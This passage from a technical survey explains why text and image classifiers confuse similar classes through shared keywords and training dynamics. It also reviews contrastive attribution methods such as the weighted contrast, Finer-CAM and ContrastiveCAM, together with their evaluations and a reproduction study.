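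Similarity in meaning alone could explain the association between keyword overlap and errors. People use much the same words for two similar intents, which produces the overlap, and the requests resemble each other as a whole, which produces the errors. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, compared the intents using simple word counts, without an attribution method, and found clusters of very similar labels around "card" and "top_up". At least part of the overlap therefore comes from the wording of the requests. A better test would compare pairs of intents that are equally similar in meaning but differ in keyword overlap. Another would delete the shared keyword and check whether the classifier still confuses the two intents.

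### A confusion traced to "card"

Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of two models in a case study in *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets*. They trained BERT, another small language model, on Banking77 and inspected its errors on the 3,080 test requests with SemLa, a visual analysis tool they had built. The most frequent confusion was between getting_spare_card and top_up_by_card_charge. The classifier mislabeled three requests for a spare card as being about topping up an account by card.

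"Card" appeared in 66.3% of the requests for these two intents. SemLa explains a prediction by linking the words of a request to those of example requests from each class, and in all three errors it linked "card" to both intents. The two intents also shared words such as "add" and "extra". Across the test set, the requests that BERT assigned to top_up_by_card_charge contained "card" more often than the requests that belonged there, and "top" and "up" less often. Battogtokh and colleagues conclude that the model associated "card" too strongly with this intent.

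The word counts alone can't show what caused the errors. A misplaced spare-card request is likely to contain "card" and lack "top up" whatever the cause, and there are only three errors. But the case suggests that a shared keyword could cause errors by counting more toward one similar class than the other.

Battogtokh and colleagues also found a confusion that keyword overlap would miss. The most frequent confusion on CLINC150 was between vaccines and cancel_reservation, two largely unrelated classes. The misclassified requests all mentioned Cuba. No cancel_reservation request did, but several named other countries, such as Spain and Mexico, and the model probably associated Cuba with these countries.

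### The first training step

A simple model shows why standard training gives shared keywords large weights early on. Suppose a classifier for 77 intents has one weight for every combination of a word and a class, all starting at zero, and $n$ training examples per class. Every class then starts with a probability of 1/77. By the formula for the loss gradient given earlier, one step of gradient descent on the whole training set changes the weight from word $w$ to class $k$ in proportion to

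$$n_{wk} - \frac{n_w}{77}$$

where $n_{wk}$ is the number of examples of class $k$ that contain the word, and $n_w$ is the number of examples in the whole training set that contain it. In effect, this step counts how often the word occurs in the class and subtracts the average over all classes. The table gives the results as multiples of $n$.

| Word | query_alarm | set_alarm | Each other class |
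|---|---|---|---|
| In every example of both alarm intents | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| In half the examples of query_alarm | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| In every example of query_alarm | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

If a word occurs in every example of both alarm intents, its weight to each intent increases by 0.97$n$. This is almost as much as the weight to query_alarm increases for a word that occurs in every query_alarm example and nowhere else. Appearing in a second class therefore reduces the increase very little when there are 77 classes, but would reduce it to zero if there were only two.

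The cue gains less weight because it is less frequent. People nearly always say "alarm" when they ask about an alarm, but they can word the question in many ways ("check", "show", "which", "when"). If "check" occurs in half the query_alarm examples, it gains 0.49$n$, about half as much as "alarm". This nearly matches the two-to-one ratio in the invented scores used earlier for "check my alarm". If everyone used "check" to ask the question, the cue would have the larger weight from the start.

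The classifier still gets "check my alarm" right. After one step, the logit for query_alarm exceeds the logit for set_alarm by 0.5$n$, all of it from "check", because "alarm" adds the same amount to both. The classifier can make mistakes when the shared keyword is more common in one of the two classes. Suppose that "card" occurs in 90% of the examples of top_up_by_card_charge and 50% of those of getting_spare_card, and that "spare" occurs in 30% of the getting_spare_card examples and in no other class (invented figures). In a request for "a spare card", "card" adds 0.4$n$ more to the top-up logit than to the correct one, while "spare" adds only 0.3$n$ more to the correct one. The classifier therefore gets the request wrong until later steps correct the weights.

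To see how the later steps go, suppose that every query_alarm request contains "alarm" and one of two equally common cues, "check" or "show", and that set_alarm requests have two equally common cues of their own. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong alarm intent, and $r$ the total probability of the 75 unrelated classes. The changes at each step are then:

- The weight from "alarm" to each alarm intent rises by $nr$.
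- The weight from "check" to query_alarm rises by $n(q+r)/2$.
- The weight from "check" to set_alarm falls by $nq/2$.

At the start, $r$ is 0.97 and $q$ is 0.01, so "alarm" gains far more weight than "check". It keeps gaining more until the total probability of the unrelated classes falls below that of the one similar class. Suppose that late in training the correct intent has a probability of 0.90, the other alarm intent 0.06, and the unrelated classes 0.04. "Alarm" now gains 0.04$n$, while "check" gains 0.05$n$ for query_alarm and loses 0.03$n$ for set_alarm. Training does learn the cue, but the shared keyword keeps the weight it gained earlier from helping to rule out the other 75 classes.

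BERT and RoBERTa turn a request into an embedding, and a final layer computes the logits from that embedding rather than by adding up word weights. If the final layer starts at zero, the first training step gives class $k$ a weight vector proportional to $\mu_k - \bar\mu$, where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of the class's examples and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all classes. Classes with similar average embeddings therefore get similar weights, and the first step barely separates them. This calculation ignores the changes that training also makes to the embeddings.

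### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In networks with several layers, depth can delay fine distinctions further. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. It learns to predict the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly. They split the statistics of the training data into separate distinctions, such as animal against plant or bird against fish. Each distinction has a strength $s$ (a singular value of the matrix that relates items to properties), which measures how much of the data it accounts for. If the network starts from small random weights of size $\epsilon$, the time it needs to learn a distinction is

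$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a distinction of strength 2 takes 3.8$\tau$ and one of strength 1 takes 6.9$\tau$. Saxe and colleagues show that in data with a tree-like structure, broader distinctions have larger strengths. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

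Between those two stages, the network increasingly predicts, wrongly, that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that a salmon is an animal and that some animals fly. This error shrinks once the network separates fish from birds. A classifier that has learned only that a request is about alarms would similarly give some support to both alarm intents.

With a single layer of weights, the time is $\tau \ln(s/\epsilon)$, so the network learns all distinctions at about the same time. The delay Saxe and colleagues describe therefore comes from depth, whereas the head start of "alarm" in the previous calculation came from its frequency and needed only one layer. Both effects may occur in a classifier like RoBERTa, but neither calculation proves it. Saxe and colleagues assume nearly uncorrelated inputs and squared error instead of cross-entropy. Their network also starts with almost no knowledge,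 while RoBERTa is pretrained on large amounts of text.

Their theory also suggests why fine distinctions suffer when examples are scarce. For a category of $K_o$ items that share $K_f$ features, hidden in a noisy dataset of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features, they define the coherence

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. If the coherence is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features has a coherence of 1.26, just high enough for the network to learn it. If only a quarter of the items are available, leaving 10 in the category out of 250, the coherence halves to 0.63 and the network doesn't learn it. This result applies to separate categories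 in random noise, so it doesn't give an exact threshold for two similar intents.

### Gradient starvation

Frequent features can also keep a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so it no longer helps the network learn other features.

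*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points in a plane. In one version, the network needed both coordinates to separate the classes, and it learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a narrow margin. The network ignored the vertical coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser didn't help. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two classes and two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces what the network finally learns about the weaker one.

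A shared keyword can't by itself starve the cue of gradient. "Alarm" leaves the classifier undecided between the two alarm intents, so their examples keep contributing to the gradient, and in the formulas above "check" keeps gaining weight as long as $q$ is above zero. But one cue can starve another. If many training requests contain both "check" and "which", a classifier may learn to rely on "check" and then fail on requests that contain only "which".

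When training examples are few, a word can look like a useful cue by chance. Suppose that "please" occurs in 20% of requests for every intent. With five training examples per intent, the chance that it appears in at least three examples of one given intent and in none of another is about 1.9%. Across all 2,926 pairs of Banking77 intents, counting both directions, this would be expected to happen about 110 times. In each of those cases, "please" looks like it distinguishes the two intents, and the model may rely on it instead of a real cue. With 100 examples per intent, such a lopsided split would be practically impossible.

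*Gradient Starvation* notes that the effect can also help. If the dominant feature remains predictive on new data, ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training set.

### Class similarity in the three datasets

These arguments predict that classifiers trained on few examples will do worst where classes are most similar, and results on the three intent datasets roughly fit this prediction. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* trained RoBERTa-Base with standard training on five examples per class. Accuracy was 74.0% on Banking77 and 75.6% on HWU64, the two datasets with clusters of similar classes, and 88.0% on CLINC150. The number of classes can't explain this ranking, since CLINC150 has the most.

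Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 92.6% with the full Banking77 training set, which averages about 130 examples per class. This is consistent with fine distinctions needing more data, but more data would also help with unrelated classes. A direct test would track errors within and between clusters separately as the number of examples grows.

Comparing average embeddings can also mislead, because an average hides the variety within a class. Two classes can have similar averages and be easy to tell apart. Classes with distant averages can still share a few confusing requests, as the CLINC150 mistakes about Cuba show.

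### Wrong and ambiguous labels in Banking77

Some Banking77 errors may come from the labels rather than from how a classifier learns. Ying and Thomas examined the labels after their classifier performed unexpectedly badly, in one case predicting a single intent for requests with up to sixteen different labels. In the training set, they found the request "how many days processing new card?" labeled contactless_not_working. Two other customers asked how long a new card would take to arrive, but one request was labeled card_arrival and the other card_delivery_estimate. Banking77's creators had acknowledged that some intents partly overlap.

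Ying and Thomas used two automated methods to search the 10,003 training requests for more such cases. The first, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data and uses its predicted probabilities on the rest to find labels that look wrong. It flagged 965 requests. The second looked for pairs of requests with very similar embeddings but different labels, and flagged 590. Both methods flagged 127 of the same requests, so the total was 1,428, or 14% of the training set. The similarity method flagged card_arrival most often, and both methods flagged many requests about top-ups. "Card" and "top_up" are also the centres of the clusters that Ying and Thomas had found by counting words.

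They did not check the flagged requests by hand, so 14% is not an error rate. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people review labels that confident learning flagged in other datasets, and 51% were wrong (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Confident learning can also miss errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-image dataset, reports that it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels with default settings. The similarity method has a different bias, because it flags correctly labelled requests whenever two intents are close in meaning.

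Ying and Thomas removed the flagged requests from both their training and test data, and their classifier's accuracy rose from 88% to 92%. Those were the requests a classifier would be most likely to get wrong even if every label were correct, so the gain doesn't show how much harm wrong labels do in training.

Label errors could also produce part of the link between keyword overlap and misclassification. LIME explains a mislabelled request with respect to its wrong label, so keywords of the true intent appear on the wrong intent's list and the two lists overlap more. If the test set contains similar mistakes, a classifier's correct predictions of the true intent are counted as errors between the same two intents.

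No attribution method can find a discriminative cue in requests that don't contain one. If 60% of the copies of a question are labeled card_arrival and 40% card_delivery_estimate, cross-entropy on those copies is lowest when the classifier gives the two intents probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The logit margin is then about 0.41, which reflects how often annotators chose each label, not wording that separates the two intents.

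## Attributing the difference between two class scores

An attribution method can explain any number that a network computes, including the difference between two of its logits. To explain why a classifier chose query_alarm rather than set_alarm, contrastive attribution replaces the target's logit $z_t$ with the logit margin $z_t - z_f$, where $f$ is the foil class. The softmax formula gives the margin a simple meaning:

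$$z_t - z_f = \log\frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

For "check my alarm", the margin of 2 corresponds to the 7.4-to-1 ratio between the probabilities of the two alarm intents. The margin is the difference between these two intents' logits, so it doesn't change when unrelated intents are added to the classifier or when every logit shifts by the same amount.

Most attribution software can already explain the margin between two class scores. A user can score the words for each logit separately and subtract, because the gradient of a difference equals the difference of the gradients, and the same holds for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. In the example, subtracting gives "alarm" a score of 0 and "check" a score of 2.

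Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use the two-class case to support attributing the difference between class scores. A two-class classifier needs only one logit, which the sigmoid function turns into the probability of the positive class. An attribution of that logit is already contrastive, because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. The same classifier can also be built with two logits and a softmax. Wang and Wang prove that for a linear model, gradient descent makes the difference between the two sets of weights equivalent to the single set. Attributing the difference between the two logits therefore gives the same explanation as attributing the single logit, whereas attributing only one of the two would give a different explanation.

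A shared keyword cancels completely only if it supports both classes equally. In the invented Banking77 example, "card" added 0.4 more to the logit of top_up_by_card_charge than to the logit of getting_spare_card, the correct intent, while "spare" added 0.3 more to the correct intent (in units of the number of training examples per class). Attributing the margin gives exactly these two numbers, which show that "card" outweighed "spare" and led to the wrong prediction. Attributing the logit of top_up_by_card_charge alone would also rank "card" first, but it would do so for correct predictions too.

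The margin also omits some information. "Check" would score 2 whether it added 2 to query_alarm or subtracted 2 from set_alarm. And a score of 0 for "alarm" doesn't show why both leading candidates were alarm intents. A user who also wants to know that needs the ordinary scores alongside the contrastive ones.

### Weighting the other classes

Sometimes the user has no particular foil in mind and wants to know why the classifier preferred the target to everything else. Wang and Wang compare three ways to do this, all of which subtract a weighted average of the other classes' attributions:

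$$\phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s, \qquad \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s = 1$$

Here $\phi^s$ is the score of a word or pixel for the logit of class $s$. The mean contrast gives every other class the same weight. The max contrast puts all the weight on the class with the highest logit after the target, which makes it a pairwise contrast with an automatically chosen foil. Wang and Wang propose a weighted contrast, in which each class's weight is its share of the probability that the target doesn't hold:

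$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}} = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

These weights come out of the softmax function itself. Raising the target's logit changes its probability at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$, and raising the logit of another class $s$ changes it at the rate $-p_t p_s$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target's probability is

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} p_t p_s \nabla z_s = p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Bigr)$$

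The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The weighted contrast in brackets is therefore the gradient of the probability on a different scale, and Cai's formula for probability maps expresses the same result as a sum of comparisons. The weighted contrast is also the gradient of $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, the log odds of the target against all other classes together. Because it leaves out the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$, it doesn't necessarily approach zero when the classifier is very confident.

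The table gives the scores for "check my alarm" with 75 unrelated classes.

| Output explained | Weight of set_alarm | "alarm" | "check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of query_alarm | none | 4 | 2 |
| Pairwise contrast with set_alarm | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.42 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Contrast with the average of the other classes | 0.01 | 3.9 | 2 |

Set_alarm has a probability of 0.10, out of the 0.24 not assigned to query_alarm, so its weight is 0.42. This removes 42% of the credit for "alarm", which is not quite enough to rank "check" first. That would require set_alarm to have more than half of the remaining probability, as it would with 54 or fewer unrelated classes. The weighted contrast thus reduces the shared-keyword effect more when the similar class has a larger share of the remaining probability.

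Wang and Wang recommend applying existing methods directly to the probability, because one backward pass then covers all classes. For the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, this gives the weighted contrast up to scale. They extend the claim to Integrated Gradients by arguing that logits grow in proportion to the input in networks without bias terms. But softmax probabilities don't, and the weights $\alpha_s$ change along the path from the baseline. Combining the Integrated Gradients scores of the logits using the final weights gives "alarm" about 1.2 times the credit of "check", while applying Integrated Gradients to the probability gives it about 1.6 times.

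### Why the average class is a poor foil

Averaging over the other classes gives the one similar class no more influence than any other. With 77 intents, set_alarm has a weight of only 1/76, so "alarm" keeps nearly all its credit. To halve that credit, the word would have to raise the scores of 38 of the 76 other intents as much as it raises query_alarm's. "Card" might come closer to this in Banking77, where many intents concern cards, but few words would in a varied set of intents.

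Standard training makes the average even less useful. Plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of a feature's last-layer weights across classes, so an average that starts near zero stays there, and subtracting it has little effect.

On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that the mean contrast looks almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM. They say this happens because the sum is divided by 199 and because positive and negative evidence from different species tends to cancel in it.

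They also criticise the max contrast because it ignores every class after the runner-up. For the two leading classes, its maps are exact negatives of each other. In one photograph, the bird's head counted towards the first-ranked species, the groove-billed ani, but counted more towards the third-ranked shiny cowbird. Only the weighted contrast showed this. Ignoring the other classes is a fault only if the user wants to know why the network ranked the ani above all other birds. If the user wants to know why it ranked the ani above the runner-up, the max contrast is correct, and evidence about cowbirds would be a distraction.

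### Contrastive relevance propagation

An earlier method ran into the limits of averaging. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, wanted to fix layer-wise relevance propagation, which gave nearly the same map for every class, even for a random set of ten classes. They trace this to the ReLU and pooling steps. These steps decide which units are active for a given picture, and only active units can receive relevance, whichever class the backward pass starts from. (Sixt and colleagues later gave a different account, based on long products of non-negative matrices.)

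Gu and colleagues compute a second map for an opposite concept, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra", and subtract it:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

In one version, the second backward pass spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes. Both passes then start with the same total, which relevance propagation preserves from layer to layer, so the two maps are on the same scale. Gu and colleagues prefer this to rescaling each map by its maximum, because a single noisy pixel can determine the maximum. In the other version, the second pass starts from the target class again, but with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed.

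In photographs that contain both a zebra and an elephant, ordinary relevance propagation highlighted both animals for either label. The contrastive maps highlighted the zebra for "zebra" and the elephant for "African elephant", even in a picture with a herd of each.

The measured gains were smaller. The researchers covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the highest point of each map and recorded how far the correct class's output fell. On VGG16, it fell by 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation and by 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided Backpropagation, another method that modifies the gradient, scored higher than all three, at 0.448. Yet Gu and colleagues list it among the methods whose maps hardly depend on the class, so a method can do well on this test while barely distinguishing between classes.

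A zebra and an elephant also occupy different parts of a picture and share few features. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps remain similar for similar classes, and they leave the problem to future work. The method's design makes this likely. Spreading a score of 6 evenly over 76 other intents would give set_alarm about 0.08, far too little to cancel the 4 points for "alarm". Reversing the target's own weights uses no information about any other class, so it can't show which evidence a particular class shares.

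### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) apply the pairwise contrast to fine-grained image classification in *Finer-CAM*. They argue that class activation maps fail on similar species because they explain the wrong output, and that a more elaborate method isn't necessary. When Grad-CAM uses the last layer before a linear classifier, it weights each feature map by the classifier's weight from that feature to the class, up to a constant. Two classes with similar classifier weights must therefore have similar maps. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weights of all pairs of classes. Most pairs had low similarity, but a typical class had a few others with very similar weights.

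Blue Grosbeak and Grandala are one such pair. Both birds have blue bodies, and they differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map for either name and focuses on the body. Finer-CAM changes the weight of feature map $k$ to

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $c$ is the target, $d$ is the similar class and $\gamma$ is the comparison strength. The body then fades and the wings stand out. The method needs no photograph of a Grandala, because it takes what it needs from the classifier's weights for that class.

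With $\gamma = 0$, Finer-CAM is ordinary Grad-CAM, and with $\gamma = 1$ it explains the logit margin. Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.6$ by default and average over the three most similar classes. In the alarm example, this default leaves "alarm" with 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 points, below the 2 points for "check". Any $\gamma$ above 0.5 would put "check" first. Zhang and colleagues also try $\gamma = 2$ in the supplement to *Finer-CAM*, which concentrates the maps on even smaller details. At that setting "alarm" would score −4, as if it counted against query_alarm, although it has no effect on the choice between the two intents.

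Averaging over three foils brings back some of the dilution described above. If set_alarm is one of the three and the other two have nothing to do with alarms, "alarm" scores 1.6, 4 and 4 in the separate comparisons, for an average of 3.2, which is above the 2 points for "check". The default therefore suits bird datasets, where a species may have several close relatives, better than intents that come in pairs. According to the supplement, the method can give the same results as ordinary Grad-CAM when no other class resembles the target. It also often fails to help when the classifier's prediction is wrong and Grad-CAM highlights large areas outside the object.

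### Subtracting before or after the ReLU

Finer-CAM combines the weights, builds one map from them, and then sets negative values to zero with a ReLU. Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps gives a different result, because the ReLU has already set each map's negative values to zero.

Suppose that a region lowers the target's logit by 1 and the foil's logit by 3, which adds 2 to the margin. If negative scores are discarded before the maps are subtracted, both maps show 0 there, and so does their difference. The same can happen with text. If "which" rarely appears in requests to set an alarm, it may mainly lower the logit of set_alarm, and discarding negative scores would remove that cue.

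| Effect of the region on target / foil | Subtract, then ReLU | ReLU, then subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 / −3 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 / −3 | 2 | 0 |

The two procedures agree on evidence that favours both classes, as long as it favours the target at least as much as the foil. They differ on evidence against a class. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, subtracting finished maps produced noisy results, while Finer-CAM left the background clean. After the subtraction, it matters much less whether the three comparisons are averaged before or after the ReLU. The two orders scored 0.192 and 0.191, respectively, on their measure of how strongly the highlighted pixels separate the target from a similar class.

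Wang and Wang avoid the problem by removing Grad-CAM's ReLU altogether. Their maps then have negative regions, which mark evidence for the target's competitors.

### ContrastiveCAMs

Setpal and Liu also keep negative values. Their ContrastiveCAM for target $k$ and foil $k'$ is the difference between two HiResCAM maps, and the averaged version subtracts the mean map of all $K$ classes:

$$C_{(k,k')} = A_k - A_{k'}, \qquad C_k^{\text{avg}} = A_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k'=1}^{K} A_{k'}$$

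If two sets of HiResCAM maps differ only by one matrix added to every class, they provably have the same ContrastiveCAMs, because the matrix cancels in the subtraction. Finer-CAM lacks this uniqueness property at its default strength, where it subtracts only 60% of the foil's map and so leaves 40% of any common shift in the explanation.

The pairwise maps also determine the prediction. Because HiResCAM values add up to the logit, the values in $C_{(k,k')}$ add up to the margin $m_{kk'}$ between the two classes, and

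$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} e^{-m_{kk'}}}$$

For "check my alarm", the margin of query_alarm is 0 against itself, 2 against set_alarm and 6 against each of the 75 unrelated intents. The formula gives $1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.186) = 0.76$, the probability that the classifier assigned to query_alarm. Setpal and Liu prefer their method to DiffGradCAM, a similar method that subtracts the average Grad-CAM map, because Grad-CAM maps don't generally add up to the logit.

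### Blurring tests on birds

Wang and Wang tested whether the weighted contrast finds evidence that separates the two leading classes. They used five fine-grained datasets, covering birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, and kept only images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the two classes, they blurred everything outside the positive regions of its map and measured the class's relative probability, which is its share of the two classes' combined probability. This share depends only on the difference between the two class scores, so it should rise if the positive regions favour the class over its rival. In a separate run, they kept only the negative regions, which should make the share fall.

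In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test on CUB-200 with their own code. They blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so that neither could gain from larger regions. The table compares the weighted version to ordinary Grad-CAM with the ReLU removed.

| CUB-200, blurred | Share at the start | Positive regions only: ordinary / weighted | Negative regions only: ordinary / weighted |
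|---|---|---|---|
| First class, 2022 study | 0.710 | 0.752 / 0.845 | 0.440 / 0.248 |
| First class, 2025 reproduction | 0.712 | 0.747 / 0.858 | 0.428 / 0.271 |
| Second class, 2022 study | 0.290 | 0.406 / 0.776 | 0.418 / 0.137 |
| Second class, 2025 reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 / 0.759 | 0.402 / 0.199 |

The two methods differ most clearly in their effect on the second-ranked class. In the reproduction, keeping the positive regions raised its share from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM. With the weighted contrast, its share rose to 0.759, enough to rank it above the original top class. Keeping the negative regions from ordinary Grad-CAM also raised its share, to 0.402. In the 2022 study, the negative regions raised it slightly more than the positive regions did. Blurring most of a picture may lower the original top class's share whatever remains visible, so much of the rise with ordinary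 Grad-CAM may have little to do with which regions it selected.

The selection of images partly explains why the weighted contrast does so well. For one photograph, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. The weighted contrast for the albatross therefore puts 94% of its weight on the fulmar, which makes it almost a pairwise contrast. When Wang and Wang blurred the negative regions of the albatross's weighted map, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835. The same procedure with ordinary Grad-CAM lowered it below 0.05.

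### What the reproduction found wrong

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the published heat maps. Their negative regions were much larger, and ordinary Grad-CAM marked more negative than positive area in every image they showed, whereas Wang and Wang report the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the 2022 paper doesn't describe its procedure in enough detail to check.

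They also found errors in the description of another experiment, in which Wang and Wang nudged the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet images in the direction given by each explanation. The weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy the most. The printed formula was wrong, and the limit on the size of the change was 0.003 instead of the stated 0.001, as Wang and Wang confirmed when asked. With these corrections, the general pattern held.

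Eriksson and colleagues also question how much these results prove. Both experiments evaluate explanations using class probabilities, and the weighted contrast is itself derived from a probability, so they find its advantage over logit explanations hardly surprising. The objection is strongest for the nudging test, because the gradient of the probability is by definition the direction that raises the probability fastest. The blurring test is less circular, because a local gradient need not predict the effect of removing whole regions. But it shows only which regions affect this network's class probabilities, and these may not be the features that separate the species in nature.

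The advantage also depends on having a close competitor. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1 (0.01 on average). Keeping the positive regions gave the first class a share of 0.981 under ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 under the weighted contrast. Keeping the negative regions showed a larger difference, with shares of 0.442 and 0.351. In such images the second class is often barely ahead of the third, so the weighted contrast spreads its weight over many classes and starts to resemble the average contrast. High confidence alone wouldn't cause this, because if the target had a probability of 0.999 and one similar class had 0.0009, that class would still get a weight of 0.9.

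The reproduction extended the method to other settings with mixed results. A version for FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, produced entirely negative maps until the researchers rescaled them. On a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, most Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image. A method that traces attention between patches worked better. Setpal and Liu say that their maps don't extend naturally to transformers, because attention mixes information from different positions. But Finer-CAM's main experiments use a vision transformer, so this difficulty doesn't always rule out such maps. It also applies only to maps drawn from late layers, and a user can still explain a logit margin with scores for the input itself.

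### Choosing the foil

The best foil is usually the class the user has in mind. For a misclassified request, this is normally the correct intent, and the contrast shows which words led the classifier to score the wrong intent higher. Eriksson and colleagues point out that this comparison remains useful even when the wrong class dominates and the weighted contrast may add little.

When the user hasn't specified a class to compare with the target, the second-ranked class is a reasonable default. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of separation, Finer-CAM scored 0.198 when it compared the target with the second-ranked class, 0.178 with the third, and 0.174 with the fourth, which was the same as with no comparison. However, the measure uses the most similar class as a reference, which favors the second-ranked class, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

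Another way to choose foils is by the similarity between classifier weights. This gives each class the same foils for every input, which makes explanations easier to compare, but it can miss an unusual rival. For example, the ranking for each CLINC150 request that mentions Cuba and leads to confusion between vaccines and cancel_reservation would pair those two intents, but a list of similar classes probably would not.

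Different foils can produce different but equally correct explanations. For a photograph of an Andean Siskin, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar birds it used as the foil. An explanation is therefore incomplete without the name of its foil. A contrast with one bird also can't show everything that identifies the species.

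A foil too different from the target brings the original problem back. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed the cross-entropy loss as if the foil were the correct label, and used its gradient in Grad-CAM. When the classifier is confident, this gradient is close to that of the logit margin. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they made a map for each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Against most of them, including "golf ball" and "minibus", the map highlighted the dog's face, as ordinary Grad-CAM did. Against "boxer", a similar breed, it highlighted the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues showed this in example pictures and did not measure it, but the arithmetic of the margin gives a reason to expect it. If play_music is the foil for "check my alarm", there is nothing to subtract, so "alarm" and "check" keep their original scores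 of 4 and 2. If the contrastive scores match the ordinary ones, the foil probably shares little evidence with the target, and a closer class may be worth trying.

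## Contrastive explanations of text classifiers and language models

Most methods that attribute the difference between two class scores come from image research. Researchers who study text have adapted the idea, and have also asked people to mark the evidence themselves or to guess a model's output from an explanation. Their results are more mixed than those of the blurring tests on birds.

### Keeping only what separates two labels

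Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the contrast to the classifier's internal representation of a text. Let $h$ be the embedding that enters the last layer and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$, so that the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$. The margin between target $t$ and foil $f$ is then $u \cdot h$, with $u = w_t - w_f$. Any part of $h$ at right angles to $u$ adds the same amount to both logits. Jacovi and colleagues remove all of it by projecting $h$ onto $u$:

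$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\,h$$

Suppose the embedding of "check my alarm" has two coordinates, one for "alarm" and one for "check", both equal to 1. To match the invented scores used earlier, the weights are (4, 2) for query_alarm, (4, 0) for set_alarm and (0, 0) for every other intent. The direction $u$ is (0, 2), and the projection turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The logit of query_alarm falls from 6 to 2, and that of set_alarm falls from 4 to 0. The projection removes the contribution of "alarm" but leaves the margin at 2.

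The second step is an intervention on the input or the embedding. For a word, the researchers replace it with a mask symbol, which RoBERTa often saw in pretraining. For a concept such as gender, they remove every direction in the embedding from which a linear classifier could predict it. The third step measures the change in the target's relative probability, as in the blurring tests on birds:

$$\delta = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} - \frac{q_t}{q_t + q_f}$$

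Here $p$ stands for the probabilities before the intervention and $q$ for those after it. Masking "check" lowers the relative probability of query_alarm from 0.88 to 0.50, so $\delta$ is 0.38. Masking "alarm" gives a $\delta$ of 0.

The projection does not change $\delta$, because it preserves the margin. Anyone who wants only $\delta$ can mask a word and compare the two probabilities directly. The projection does change the distribution over all the classes. In the example with 77 intents, projecting with set_alarm as the foil lowers the probability of query_alarm from 0.76 to 0.09, because "alarm" no longer rules out the unrelated intents. With play_music as the foil, the probability falls only to 0.67.

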